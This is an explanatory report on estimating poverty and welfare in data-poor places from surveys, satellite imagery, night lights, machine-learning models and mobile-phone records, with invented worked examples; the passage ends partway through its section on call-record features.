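# Estimating the welfare of data-poor communities from satellite imagery and machine learning

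## What is being estimated, and why is it unknown for so many communities?

Satellite-based welfare estimation is a way of working out how poor a place is without visiting it. Researchers train a computer model to predict household survey results from satellite images of the surveyed places, then run the model on places that no surveyor has reached. Night-time lights and mobile-phone records can supplement the images. The usual product is a poverty map, which shows estimated poverty or wealth for each small area of a country or region.

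Such a model is trained to reproduce a number computed from a questionnaire, called the label, rather than welfare itself. Two quite different numbers can serve as the label, and the choice between them can change who is counted as poor.

### Consumption and assets

Official poverty rates in poor countries are usually based on consumption, the value of what a household uses over a period, including food it grew itself. Statisticians divide this total by the number of people in the household and compare the result with a poverty line. The share of people below the line is the headcount rate. The poverty gap also counts how far below the line they are, as a fraction of the line, so a person living on $2.40 a day under a $3 line contributes a gap of 0.2. Measuring consumption takes a long interview, with detailed questions about food, fuel, rent and schooling.

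An asset index is quicker to collect. The interviewer notes what the household owns, what its floor is made of and where its water comes from, and a formula turns the answers into one score. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which supply most of the training data for satellite models, record possessions and housing this way and do not measure consumption. The wealth index that comes with a DHS ranks households within one country at one time, so scores from Malawi and Peru are not on the same scale. *The International Wealth Index (IWI)* (Smits and Steendijk, 2015) proposed an index with fixed weights that runs from 0 to 100 and is comparable across countries and years. According to Global Data Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about IWI*, its weights come from 2.1 million households in 165 datasets, covering 97 countries and 15 years. They were calculated with principal component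 analysis, which finds the single weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences between households.

Global Data Lab's *Computing IWI* gives the full formula, which starts from a constant of 25.00 and adds or subtracts points for twelve items. The table below applies it to three invented households. None of them owns a car or any costly durable that isn't listed. The consumption figures in the last row are also invented.

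| Item | Farm family | Town family | Roadside family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Television | none | 8.61 | none |
| Refrigerator | none | 8.43 | none |
| Phone | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.13 |
| Bicycle | 1.85 | none | none |
| Cheap utensil (radio, chair, clock) | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Electricity | none | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| Water | borehole, −2.30 | private tap, 7.95 | standpipe, −2.30 |
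| Floor | earth, −7.56 | cement, 1.23 | cement, 1.23 |
| Toilet | open pit, −7.44 | latrine with slab, −1.09 | open pit, −7.44 |
| Sleeping rooms | two, 0.38 | two, 0.38 | one, −3.70 |
| **IWI** | **21.2** | **69.8** | **32.1** |
| **Consumption per person per day** | **$3.60** | **$2.40** | **$1.90** |

The farm family has had two good harvests and eats well. With a poverty line of $3, it is the only one of the three that is not poor, yet it has the lowest IWI. The town family bought its refrigerator and television while the father had a wage. He lost his job in spring and the family has cut back on food, but it still has the appliances. Global Data Lab considers the index's insensitivity to such shocks a merit, because people buy durables for long use and shocks hardly change who has them, so the index reflects a household's long-term position. This insensitivity is a drawback for an agency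 that wants to know who is hungry this season. Neither number is wrong, but they may not capture what people themselves value.

The weights reflect how ownership of one item goes along with ownership of the others, not price, so a car adds only 4.65 points and a phone adds 7.13. The scoring rules also credit every car owner with an expensive and a cheap utensil, and every phone owner with a cheap utensil, which brings the car to about 15 points and the phone to about 11. Electricity adds 8 points, and whether a family has it depends largely on where the government ran the power lines. If a line reached the farm family's village, the family could gain those 8 points without any change in its consumption.

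### Why a national survey cannot describe one district

Visiting a random sample of households scattered across a country would be extremely expensive, so surveyors sample in two stages. They first draw a set of census enumeration areas, each a village or a few urban blocks, typically with around 100 households (Tarozzi and Deaton, 2009, *Using Census and Survey Data to Estimate Poverty and Inequality*). Then they pick some households within each area. These households form a cluster, and their average welfare is one data point for a satellite model. The Dominican Republic's 2025 household survey, for example, sampled 35,238 dwellings in 1,751 clusters, or about 20 per cluster (Color Visión, *ENHOGAR-MICS 2025 revela avances en la niñez dominicana*).

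Surveying households in clusters reduces travel but provides less information per household, because neighbours resemble each other. The twentieth household in a village adds much less than the first household in a new one. With *b* households per cluster and a correlation of ρ between neighbours, the variance of an estimate is 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ times that of a simple random sample of the same size.

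In an invented country with 200 districts of equal size and a poverty rate of 40%, a survey covers 10,000 households in 400 clusters of 25. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 5.8, and the national estimate has a 95% margin of error of only about 2.4 percentage points. But an average district has two clusters, or 50 households, so its margin is roughly 33 points, and the same district could easily come out at 10% or at 70%. If the clusters fall at random, about 27 districts get none. For most districts in most surveys, a direct estimate, which is computed only from the sampled households in an area, is either useless or nonexistent.

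Larger samples do solve the problem for districts and provinces. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (2026), India's latest National Family Health Survey covered nearly 679,000 households across 715 districts. That is about 950 per district. The Dominican survey, which reports results by province, has around 1,100 dwellings for each of its 32 provinces (counting the capital district as one). At that rate, the invented country would need some 200,000 interviews instead of 10,000, and it would still have no reliable figures for villages.

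### Filling the gap with a census

A census covers every village, but in most developing countries it does not collect data on income or consumption. Small area estimation combines the census with a household survey that does, and the World Bank's standard version is the method that Chris Elbers, Jean Lanjouw and Peter Lanjouw published in 2003. Analysts use the survey to fit an equation that predicts consumption from characteristics recorded in both sources, such as schooling, occupation, household size and type of floor. They then apply the equation to every household in the census. Because the predictions are imperfect, they add to each one a random error of the size seen in the survey, compute the poverty rate of each area, and repeat the process many times. The average over the repetitions is the estimate for the area, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. *Poverty Mapping*, by the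 World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, lists the Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw method as one of several in common use for small area estimation.

The results looked precise. Tarozzi and Deaton report that Kenya's map gave poverty rates with a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate for areas of 10,000 people, and about a tenth for areas of 100,000. By 2009 at least sixteen countries had such maps, and governments or donors had distributed hundreds of millions of dollars based on them.

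Tarozzi and Deaton doubted the sharpness. The method requires what they call area homogeneity: households with the same census answers must have the same distribution of consumption in the small area as in the wider region. They give everyday reasons why this fails. Owning a bicycle means one thing on flat land and another in steep hills, and owning a television depends on whether there is electricity or a signal. A year of schooling pays more in one local labour market than in the next. Written as an equation, with *X* for the answers that the survey and the census share,

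consumption = β·*X* + area effect + cluster effect + household effect.

Household effects cancel out when analysts average over thousands of households. The area effect does not, because every household in the area shares it. It can be learned only from a large sample from that area, which is what was missing in the first place. Tarozzi and Deaton tested how much this matters using Mexico's 2000 census, which did record income. They drew artificial surveys from the census, ran the imputation and compared the results with the true values. The maps were informative about which areas were poor, but the stated margins of error were misleading for a substantial fraction of areas and contained the true value much less often than they should have. Demombynes, Elbers and colleagues (2007), in *How Good a Map?*, also compared estimates with true local values and found that the method tracked average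 expenditure and poverty more closely than inequality.

The same objection applies when satellite images replace census forms, because researchers must still assume that a metal roof, for example, indicates the same level of wealth in an unsurveyed district as in the surveyed ones.

### Why the data are missing

The first reason is that surveys are expensive. The US government's last contract for the DHS was worth $236.8 million over 2024–2029, and the programme had about 60 surveys planned. Around a fifth of the US money went to core work such as the public data archive, according to PRB's *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025). Dividing the rest by 60 gives roughly $3 million per survey, not counting contributions from the countries and other donors. A finance ministry with little money has many other uses for $3 million, and the poorest countries depend most on outside funding.

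War makes other places hard to survey because interviewers cannot work safely, people flee, and a sample drawn before the fighting no longer matches who lives there. Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* argues that without representative data from humanitarian settings, nobody can hold governments to account for what happens when aid stops. Remote settlements are hard to survey because they take so long to reach. A survey team needs several days to cover a single cluster in a village two days' walk from a road, so a team short of time or fuel has a strong incentive to substitute a cluster that is easier to reach.

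Old censuses then make all of this worse. A census usually happens once a decade and in some countries much less often. It is the list from which surveyors draw their clusters, so a settlement founded since the last count has no chance of selection. It is also the second half of small area estimation. Analysts who pair a new survey with a ten-year-old census are predicting the consumption of households as they were ten years ago, with an equation that describes today. (Some people are missing even where the survey team does arrive, among them those who live in no fixed household.)

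### The DHS after 2025

The United States stopped funding the DHS in February 2025, according to The DHS Program, though some accounts say January. The programme had run since 1984 and carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries. Abdel Ghany (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written evidence* that the cut affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress in 25 countries. The archive stayed online, but new researchers could not register for the data until the programme later reopened access (King, *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*).

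DHS surveys supplied 57% of the child mortality data for the least developed countries in the UN's 2024 population estimates, compared with 16% worldwide, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable share for wealth labels, but most satellite models of Africa were trained on DHS clusters.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation kept the programme going by giving ICF, the American company that runs it, $39 million for 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the archive open and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Jerving (2026) reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that 16 surveys were under way by February 2026, though some countries had postponed theirs for lack of money and ICF had paused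 the five-yearly revision of the questionnaire. In May, 15 surveys were under way, and the programme had released six new datasets in the previous six months.

As of late August 2026, Abdel Ghany knew of no governance structure for a successor. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and a UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. American money may return in another form, as the State Department has invited proposals for "innovations" in population surveys. This is one of twelve calls for global health projects that KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism* listed in November 2026, when it had found no announced awards. The resulting surveys would be a poor replacement for the DHS in estimating welfare. Applicants must show that they can work more cheaply or faster than traditional surveys such as the DHS, but their samples need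 not be nationally representative, according to the State Department's *Advancing Global Health APS, Round 2b Q&A*. The call emphasizes measuring disease, so a funded survey would not necessarily collect the asset data needed for a wealth index.

The survey labels used to train satellite models will likely become increasingly outdated relative to the images. New images arrive every few days, but in a country whose last DHS was in 2022 and whose next one has no funder, the labels will still date from 2022.

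### How to judge an estimate

Researchers report the accuracy of these models with a few standard measures, which can give different pictures of the same predictions. The table shows an example with ten invented villages, giving the IWI measured by a survey and the IWI predicted by a model for each. An aid programme wants to reach every village with a measured IWI below 20 (villages A, B and C), and it can afford to serve four.

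| Village | Measured IWI | Predicted IWI | Measured rank (1 = poorest) | Predicted rank | Should get aid | Gets aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 24 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| B | 16 | 20 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| C | 19 | 31 | 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| D | 23 | 22 | 4 | 2 | no | yes |
| E | 27 | 29 | 5 | 5 | no | no |
| F | 31 | 27 | 6 | 4 | no | yes |
| G | 36 | 38 | 7 | 8 | no | no |
| H | 42 | 35 | 8 | 7 | no | no |
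| I | 55 | 46 | 9 | 9 | no | no |
| J | 69 | 58 | 10 | 10 | no | no |

**R²** is the share of the variation in measured values that the predictions account for. The ten squared errors add up to 580, and the squared distances of the villages' measured values from their average of 33 add up to 2,936, so R² is 1 − 580/2,936, or 0.80. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that predicted 33 for every village would score 0. Some papers use the name R² for the squared correlation, which isn't lowered when predictions are stretched or squeezed in a regular way. For these same predictions, it would be 0.89.

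R² also depends heavily on which villages are in the test. Without the two richest, I and J, it drops from 0.80 to 0.49, even though the predictions are the same. Much of the 0.80 came from distinguishing comfortable places from poor ones, which is easier than distinguishing poor places from very poor ones and less useful to an aid agency. For comparison, a 2019 model of the Philippines described by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reached 0.63 using roads, buildings, points of interest and night lights.

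**Rank correlation** compares the two orderings without using the scores themselves. It is 1 if they match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. In the table it is 0.85. For a programme that works up from the poorest village, rank correlation is more relevant than R², but like R², it is higher when I and J are in the right order at the top, where no aid is going.

**Exclusion error** is the share of those who should receive aid but don't. The programme serves the four villages with the lowest predictions, B, D, A and F, and misses C, so its exclusion error is one in three, or 33%. **Inclusion error** is the share of recipients who do not meet the criterion. Here that is D and F, two of the four villages served, or 50%. To reach C, the programme would have to serve six villages, which would cut the exclusion error to zero but leave the inclusion error at 50% and raise the cost by half.

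How the programme uses the predictions matters as much as their accuracy. The model has an R² of 0.80, but if the programme had served every village with a *predicted* IWI below 20 instead of ranking the villages, it would have served none, because the lowest prediction in the table is exactly 20.

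## How does a model turn satellite images and night lights into a wealth estimate?

To produce predictions like those in the table above, researchers cut out the piece of satellite image around each surveyed cluster and convert its pixels into a list of numbers, called features. They then fit an equation that relates the features to the survey labels, and apply it to places that have images but no survey. The methods differ mostly in how they obtain the features.

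### Night lights

The simplest feature is a single number, the brightness of a place at night. US Air Force weather satellites have recorded night-time light since the 1970s. The Air Force designed the sensors to detect moonlit clouds, but they also picked up the lights of towns. The satellites passed over every place between 8:30 and 10 in the evening. Scientists at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, discarded nights with cloud, bright moonlight, aurora or forest fires and averaged the rest, about 39 nights a year. They published the average as a whole number from 0 to 63 for each pixel of just under a square kilometre.

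In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) compared changes in the brightness of night lights with changes in GDP. They found that a 1% increase in a country's lights goes with an increase of roughly 0.3% in its measured GDP, so if lights grow by 20%, the predicted growth is about 6%. For countries with poor national accounts, they averaged this prediction with the official growth figure, giving the two roughly equal weight. Lights can also reveal growth in places too small to have a GDP figure. After people discovered rubies and sapphires in late 1998 near Ilakaka, a truck stop in Madagascar, lights appeared where the satellites had recorded none, and they spread and brightened over the next five years.

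Henderson and colleagues considered night lights better suited to comparing growth than income levels, because the light from an area depends on how many people live there as well as on their incomes. Bangladesh, for example, had an average brightness of 2.0 and Canada 0.9, although Canada's GDP per person was about 34 times higher.

In the poorest countries, night lights often can't distinguish one place from another because both appear dark. Brightness was zero in 99.7% of Madagascar's pixels and 99.5% of Mozambique's, compared with 1% in the Netherlands. Much of that dark land is empty, but not all of it. *Estimating global economic well-being with unlit settlements* (McCallum, Kyba and colleagues, 2022) compared a 2015 night-light image with a map of the world's buildings and found no detectable light in 19% of the built-up area. The unlit share was 39% in Africa and 65% in rural Africa.

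Their image came from a newer sensor, VIIRS, which has sharper pixels (about 750 metres wide) but passes over at 1:30 in the morning, when most people have switched off their lamps. A few bulbs in a small village can also be fainter than the moonlight reflected by the ground. A settlement that looks unlit may therefore well have electricity. In Europe, 16% of the built-up area also looks unlit.

McCallum and colleagues then used the share of built-up area without light to predict whether a community was poorer, average or richer, and they were right 87% of the time across 49 countries. The test is coarse, because it has only three classes and always guessing the most common one would also be right fairly often. The unlit share also cannot rank completely dark villages, because it is 100% for all of them, even if one has metal roofs and a paved road and another has neither. The building map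 misses some thatched houses, so it may leave out the poorest hamlets.

### Matching a daytime image to a cluster

Daytime images show differences between villages that are dark at night. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) built what became a standard pipeline for using these images. Their labels came from 19,669 clusters in 23 African countries, where DHS teams interviewed more than 500,000 households between 2009 and 2016. They computed an asset index for each household and averaged it over each cluster. The index weights came from their pooled sample rather than from the IWI.

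The images came from Landsat, a series of American satellites whose pictures are free and have pixels 30 metres wide. Because clouds hide the ground in many of the pictures, the researchers took all images from a three-year period and kept the median of the cloud-free values for each pixel. This also evens out the seasons, so that a village photographed after the rains doesn't look richer than one photographed before them. The researchers then cut out a tile of 224 by 224 pixels, or 6.72 km on each side, around each cluster. Landsat records seven bands, including infrared and heat, so each tile contains about 350,000 numbers.

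Each tile covers 45 square kilometres, which is a lot of land for one village. The tile is wide because the DHS protects its respondents' privacy by randomly shifting the published coordinates of each cluster, by up to 2 km in towns and up to 10 km in the countryside. A tile this wide usually still contains the village. If the shift is more than 4.75 km, however, the village is outside the tile whatever the direction of the shift, and the model matches the village's wealth to an image of a different place. To measure the effect, Yeh and colleagues shifted the coordinates further, observed how much accuracy fell, and extrapolated back to no shift. They estimated that the DHS's shifts lower the squared correlation between predicted and measured wealth by about 0.07.

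### Pretraining on night lights

A convolutional neural network can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in a tile. This matters because the pixel in row 40 and column 17 may be a roof in one tile and a field in the next, so a regression on the raw pixels would fail. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter gives a high value where the pixels beneath it match its pattern, such as a bright line on a dark background. Later layers apply more filters to those values, so lines can combine into something like a street grid. The last layer before the output produces a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which are the features.

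Training gradually adjusts the filters until the outputs match the labels. But the network has millions of weights, and a national survey may have only a few hundred clusters. With so few examples, the network can fit the labels of the surveyed clusters almost perfectly and still predict poorly elsewhere.

Jean and colleagues got around the shortage of survey data in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (2016) by training first on brightness at night, which is available for every place on Earth. *On monitoring development indicators using high resolution satellite images* (2017) describes the procedure. They took a network that could already sort ordinary images into 1,000 categories and retrained it to predict a place's brightness at night from a daytime satellite image. They then used the values in the network's last layer as features in a regression that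 predicts surveyed assets and consumption. The survey data only had to determine the weights of this regression, because the network's filters were already trained.

The idea is that roads, large buildings and dense settlement go along with both light and wealth. *Global High-Resolution Estimates of the United Nations Human Development Index* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2023) notes that in the study's five African countries, daytime images predicted the assets of the poorest people better than night lights did. Still, the pretraining has the same limitation as the lights themselves, because the correct answer for every dark village is zero. This stage therefore doesn't train the network to distinguish thatch roofs from metal ones in places without light.

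### Training on wealth directly

Yeh and colleagues had nearly 20,000 clusters, enough to train directly on the asset index. They trained one network to predict the index from the Landsat tile and another to predict it from a tile of night lights, then combined the two sets of features in a final regression. In their main test, they divided the countries into five groups and predicted wealth in each group with a model trained only on other countries. The squared correlation with surveyed wealth averaged 0.70 across these surveys and was at least 0.50 in every country. It rose to 0.83 when they averaged villages into districts, because some of the errors cancel out.

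They also ran Jean's approach on their own data. An aid programme using the direct model to pick out villages below median wealth would have classified 81% of villages correctly, compared with 75% for pretraining on night lights and 62% for a regression on average brightness. Random guessing would get 50%. Direct training was better even with only 5% of the surveyed clusters, fewer than 1,000, which is surprising because pretraining is supposed to help most when labels are scarce.

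The night-lights network alone did about as well as the Landsat network, and almost as well as the two combined. One likely reason it did so well, despite what McCallum and colleagues found about unlit settlements, is that it received a tile of lights rather than a single number. A dark village five kilometres from a lit town has some light at the edge of its tile, while a remote one has none, and remote villages tend to be poorer. Daytime images helped in other cases. In southern Nigeria, gas flares from oil production are among the brightest things in the night image, but the combined model did not mistake them for rich neighbourhoods.

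Much of the R² of 0.70 comes from distinguishing wealthier clusters from poorer ones, and less of it from distinguishing the poor from the nearly poor. The ten-village example had the same weakness, since its R² fell sharply when the two richest villages were removed.

The computing takes little time compared with a survey. Producing a wealth map of Nigeria from raw images took less than 30 hours, including four hours of training.

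### Random features: MOSAIKS

Training a neural network takes special hardware and expertise, and researchers have to repeat it for every new label. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (Rolf, Proctor and colleagues, 2020) proposed MOSAIKS (Multi-task Observation using Satellite Imagery and Kitchen Sinks), which uses small patches cut at random from the satellite images as filters instead of training them. Each feature records how much a tile resembles one patch, which might come from a city or from farmland.

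In simplified form, the feature for patch *k* is

*x*ₖ = average over all positions *p* of max(0, *P*ₖ · *W*ₚ),

where *P*ₖ is the patch, *W*ₚ is the equally large window of the image at position *p*, and the dot means multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results.

Suppose the patch is two pixels, (−1, +1), so it matches a step from dark to bright. In an invented row of pixels across a town, shadows (2) alternate with roofs (8), giving 2, 8, 2, 8, 2. Sliding the patch along this row gives 6, −6, 6, −6. The formula replaces the negative values with zero, and the average of 6, 0, 6, 0 is 3. A row across a bare field, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, gives zero everywhere, so the feature separates the town from the field although their average brightness is similar. If the negative values were kept, they would cancel out the positive ones and the town would also score zero.

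With thousands of such features for each place *i*, the last step is ridge regression, which chooses the weights β to minimize

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − β₀ − β · *x*ᵢ)² + λ Σₖ βₖ².

The first sum is the squared error on the labels *y*ᵢ, as in ordinary regression. The second is a penalty on large weights. When there are more features than labels, ordinary regression can reproduce every label exactly by balancing huge positive weights against huge negative ones, and the result falls apart on new images. The penalty prevents this. Researchers choose λ by holding back some of the labels, fitting the model to the rest with different values of λ, and keeping the value that predicts the held-back labels best. For a given λ, a computer finds the weights in a single calculation. If *X* is the matrix of features and *y* the list of labels, both with their averages subtracted, and *I* is the identity matrix, the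 solution is

β = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*.

A large λ also pulls the predictions toward the average, which is one reason such models tend to overestimate the wealth of poor places.

Rolf and colleagues report accuracy competitive with deep neural networks, with orders of magnitude less computation. Because the features do not depend on the label, one team can compute them for the whole world and share them for free. A statistics office could then download a table of them and predict forest cover, house prices or wealth with a regression on an ordinary computer.

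### Adding data that are not images

Chi, Fang and colleagues extended wealth maps to the whole developing world in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021). Like the other models, their Relative Wealth Index is fitted to DHS wealth scores, but its features include Facebook data on mobile connectivity as well as satellite imagery. The connectivity data were among the most important features in the model, according to *Using Facebook advertising data to describe the socio-economic situation of Syrian refugees*. That study's findings in Lebanon may explain why. Syrian refugees on Facebook there were more likely than their hosts to use slow 2G and 3G connections and less likely to have an iPhone.

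The index is called "relative" because, like the DHS scores it is fitted to, it only compares places within one country. In a later replication, its R² at cluster level was 0.54. For countries such as Afghanistan and Algeria, the published error table lists only a predicted error, not a measured one.

Marty and Duhaut (2024), in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, combined satellite data with Facebook data and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Across 63,854 clusters in 59 countries, their model explained 55% of the variation in wealth between clusters in the average country, with a range of 14% to 85%. The most important features were night lights, OpenStreetMap and land cover. Facebook data were not among them, so the importance of connectivity seems to depend on what else is in the model. Connectivity data probably also have a limit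 much like that of night lights, since they cannot distinguish between villages where nobody is online.

### Self-supervised pretraining

The newest models again use Jean's approach of training a network on one task before fitting it to survey labels, but the first task no longer needs labels because the training targets come from the images themselves. This is called self-supervised pretraining.

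In one common version, researchers hide most of an image and train the network to fill in the missing parts from the rest. To do this well, the network needs features that capture how the parts of a landscape relate to each other. A road that enters a hidden square on one side probably leaves it on the other, and a square surrounded by small metal roofs probably contains more of them. In another version, the network receives two pictures of the same place, perhaps from different seasons, and training makes their features more similar to each other and less similar to those of other places. The resulting features should depend more on things that stay the same, such as buildings and roads, than on haze or the colour of the grass.

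After this stage, researchers usually discard the part of the network that filled in the gaps and use features from the rest in a regression to predict survey labels, as Jean and colleagues did. They can also continue training the whole network on the labels, which is called fine-tuning.

Learning to reconstruct daytime images has the clearest advantage over night lights in the places that are hardest to measure. Two unlit villages have the same brightness at night but look different by day, and a network that has to reconstruct both daytime images must represent the difference. However, this first stage does not train the network to predict wealth. The network can become very good at reconstructing forest canopy and sand dunes, which cover far more land than villages do. Whether its features also separate poor villages from very poor ones depends on the second stage, which still requires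 surveys.

### From provinces to municipalities

All of these methods need labels for small places, but many statistics exist only for large ones. For example, the United Nations publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person on a scale from 0 to 1, for countries. Researchers have calculated it for 1,739 provinces, but everyone within a province gets the same score. DW points out that the Mexican state of Guerrero has a single score for all 81 of its municipalities.

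Sherman, Proctor and colleagues (2026), in *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery*, estimated the HDI of 61,530 municipalities by training a model on the provinces. These municipalities are home to about 7.58 billion people, according to Caltech's *measuring local well being from space*. The method depends on MOSAIKS being linear. If the HDI of a small tile of land is a weighted sum of its features, then the average HDI of a province is the same weighted sum of its average features:

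HDI(province) = β · (average of *x* over the province's tiles) + error.

The weights β are the same in both cases, so researchers can estimate them from provinces and apply them to municipalities.

As an invented example, suppose the regression on provinces uses one feature, *x*, and gives HDI = 0.50 + 0.40*x*. A province has two municipalities with equal populations, one on the coast where *x* is 0.7 and one inland where it is 0.3. The province's average *x* is 0.5, so the model predicts an HDI of 0.70 for the province, 0.78 for the coastal municipality and 0.62 for the inland one. The province's known HDI is 0.67, so the researchers subtract 0.03 from both municipal estimates, which gives 0.75 and 0.59. Because of this adjustment, called mean-anchoring, the satellite model only has to estimate differences within the province.

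The method would fail if the relationship were curved. If HDI were equal to *x*², the two municipalities, with *x* values of 0.7 and 0.3, would have HDIs of 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. But squaring the province's average *x* of 0.5 gives 0.25. This is why researchers cannot simply train an ordinary neural network, which models curved relationships, on large areas and then apply it to small ones.

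Sherman and colleagues computed 4,000 MOSAIKS features for each of about 151 million tiles, roughly a kilometre wide, from images with 4.8-metre pixels. They added 21 features for night lights, each giving the share of people who live at a certain level of brightness. They then averaged the features across each province, weighting tiles by population rather than land area. The model explained 52% of the differences between provinces of the same country with population weights, but only 24% with area weights. The estimates therefore depend on a good population map as well as good images.

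The paper also gives a much higher figure, 96%, for all provinces worldwide. Most of that comes from adding each country's known average to the predictions, so it is weak evidence of how well the satellite model works. The tests below are more informative because they compare predictions with measured values for areas smaller than those used in training.

| What the model predicted | Compared with | Variation explained within countries | Variation explained within provinces |
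|---|---|---|---|
| HDI of municipalities, Indonesia | official figures, 2019 | 61% | 53% |
| HDI of municipalities, Mexico | census, 2010 | 45% | 29% |
| HDI of municipalities, Brazil | census, 2010 | 48% | 20% |
| IWI of DHS clusters, 41 countries | surveys, 2012–2019 | 56% | 36% |
| Night lights of municipalities, worldwide | satellite, 2019 | 63% | 57% |

The column for provinces is the important one because the provincial averages were known beforehand. Some of the gap between Indonesia and the other two countries may arise because the images are from 2019, which makes the model's estimates for Mexico and Brazil nine years newer than the census figures.

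A deeper problem may be that the method assumes images and welfare are related in the same way within provinces as between them. Dense building is a plausible counterexample. A province with many dense settlements is usually more urban and better off than its neighbours, but within a city the densest neighbourhood may be a slum. Tarozzi and Deaton criticized this assumption in census-based poverty maps.

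When municipal estimates replace provincial figures, 58% of people move to a different fifth of their country's HDI distribution. The paper concludes from this that more than half of the world's population was previously in the wrong fifth, but "wrong" is too strong because the municipal figures are estimates too. In Brazil, they explain only a fifth of the variation within provinces, so some people must have moved from the right group to the wrong one. In countries without provincial data, the calculation also starts with everyone in the middle fifth, which guarantees that many will move.

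The estimates can still be worth having. In a simulated programme for the 10% of Mexicans with the lowest HDI, choosing municipalities instead of whole states raised the share of correctly targeted people from 32.3% to 43.7%. (The simulation had to assume how much HDI varies among people in the same municipality.)

### What the images show

How much a model can pick up depends first of all on the size of the pixels.

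| Imagery | Width of a pixel | What can be made out |
|---|---|---|
| Older night lights (Henderson and colleagues) | about 930 m | towns, large industrial sites |
| VIIRS night lights (McCallum and colleagues) | about 750 m | lit neighbourhoods |
| Landsat (Yeh and colleagues) | 30 m | fields, main roads, the edge of a town |
| Planet (Sherman and colleagues) | 4.8 m | larger buildings, smaller roads |
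| High-resolution commercial images | 0.5 m | single roofs, cars |

Satellite images with half-metre pixels can show what a roof is made of. Marx and colleagues used them in a Nairobi slum in 2017, treating shiny roofs as a sign that people had invested in their homes. In a Landsat image, the same house fills only a small part of one pixel, so its roof only slightly affects the pixel's colour.

It is hard to tell which features of an image a model uses. Yeh and colleagues examined their network's filters and found some that respond to urban areas, farmland, water and desert. Sherman and colleagues instead compared their HDI estimates with maps of other variables. Within countries, population density accounted for 33% of the variation in the estimates, building density for 16% and road density for 14%. These three measures overlap, and even combined with temperature, rainfall, terrain, forest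 and cropland, they accounted for only 33%. The other two thirds of the variation comes from something in the images that these maps don't capture and nobody has identified.

In the 2023 working paper, Sherman and colleagues found that night lights alone explained about 38% of the differences between provinces of the same country. Adding features from daytime images raised this to 46%, with the largest gains in regions with a low Human Development Index (HDI).

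Some parts of welfare are barely visible from above. A clinic with medicine, for example, looks the same as one without it. Sherman and colleagues trained separate models for the components of the Human Development Index. The models explained 56% of the within-country variation in income and 51% in adults' years of schooling, but only 5% in life expectancy.

Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) tested this far more broadly in *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, running 115 large experiments that used the same kind of image and the same method to predict different measured variables. On average, the predictions explained about half of the variation. Variables that describe human society were generally as easy to predict as natural ones. For example, the R² was 0.55 for both female literacy and bird diversity.

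Satellite images do not show literacy, so a model can predict it only because women who can read tend to live in places that look different, with more roads and denser housing. The model predicts most of an asset index in the same indirect way. Of the twelve items in the International Wealth Index (IWI), a satellite might detect electric light and perhaps a car, but not a refrigerator, a cement floor or a phone. The wealth estimate for a village is in effect the average wealth of surveyed villages that look like it. A successful literacy campaign, or a drought that empties the grain stores but leaves the houses as they were, would not change how the village looks, so the model's estimate would not change either.

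These models also cannot distinguish between neighbours. The farm family, the town family and the roadside family in the first table had IWI scores of 21, 70 and 32. If all three lived in the same tile, the model would give them the same estimate.

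## What do mobile-phone records show that images do not?

A satellite model would give families who live side by side the same estimate, even if some are richer than others. A phone operator could still tell them apart, because their phones leave separate records and richer people tend to use their phones differently from poorer people.

### From call records to features

According to *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018), each call record contains the phone numbers of the caller and the receiver, the date and time, the duration and cost, and the cell tower nearest to each of them. It does not contain what they said. Operators also log text messages, airtime purchases (top-ups), internet use and mobile money, a service for sending and storing money by phone. The table below shows one day of records for an invented subscriber.

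| Time | Event | Other person | Length or amount | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:10 | outgoing call | P | 40 seconds | 1 |
| 12:30 | top-up | none | $0.20 | 2 |
| 12:35 | outgoing call | Q | 60 seconds | 2 |
| 19:50 | incoming call | P | 200 seconds | 1 |
| 22:15 | incoming call | R | 100 seconds | 1 |

Software turns these lines into features. The subscriber had four calls averaging 100 seconds, used two towers, and topped up by $0.20. Two of the calls were incoming, and two were in the evening or at night. A common feature for describing how calls are spread over contacts is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of calls with each person. The shares here are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.5. It would be zero if all four calls were with P, and it grows as people spread their calls over more contacts.

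The number of features grows quickly because software can split and summarize each measure in several ways. For example, it can compute the time between calls and the time between texts, separately for weekdays and weekends and for day and night, and then take the average, median and spread of each. Recent studies use about 1,000 to 2,000 features per person.

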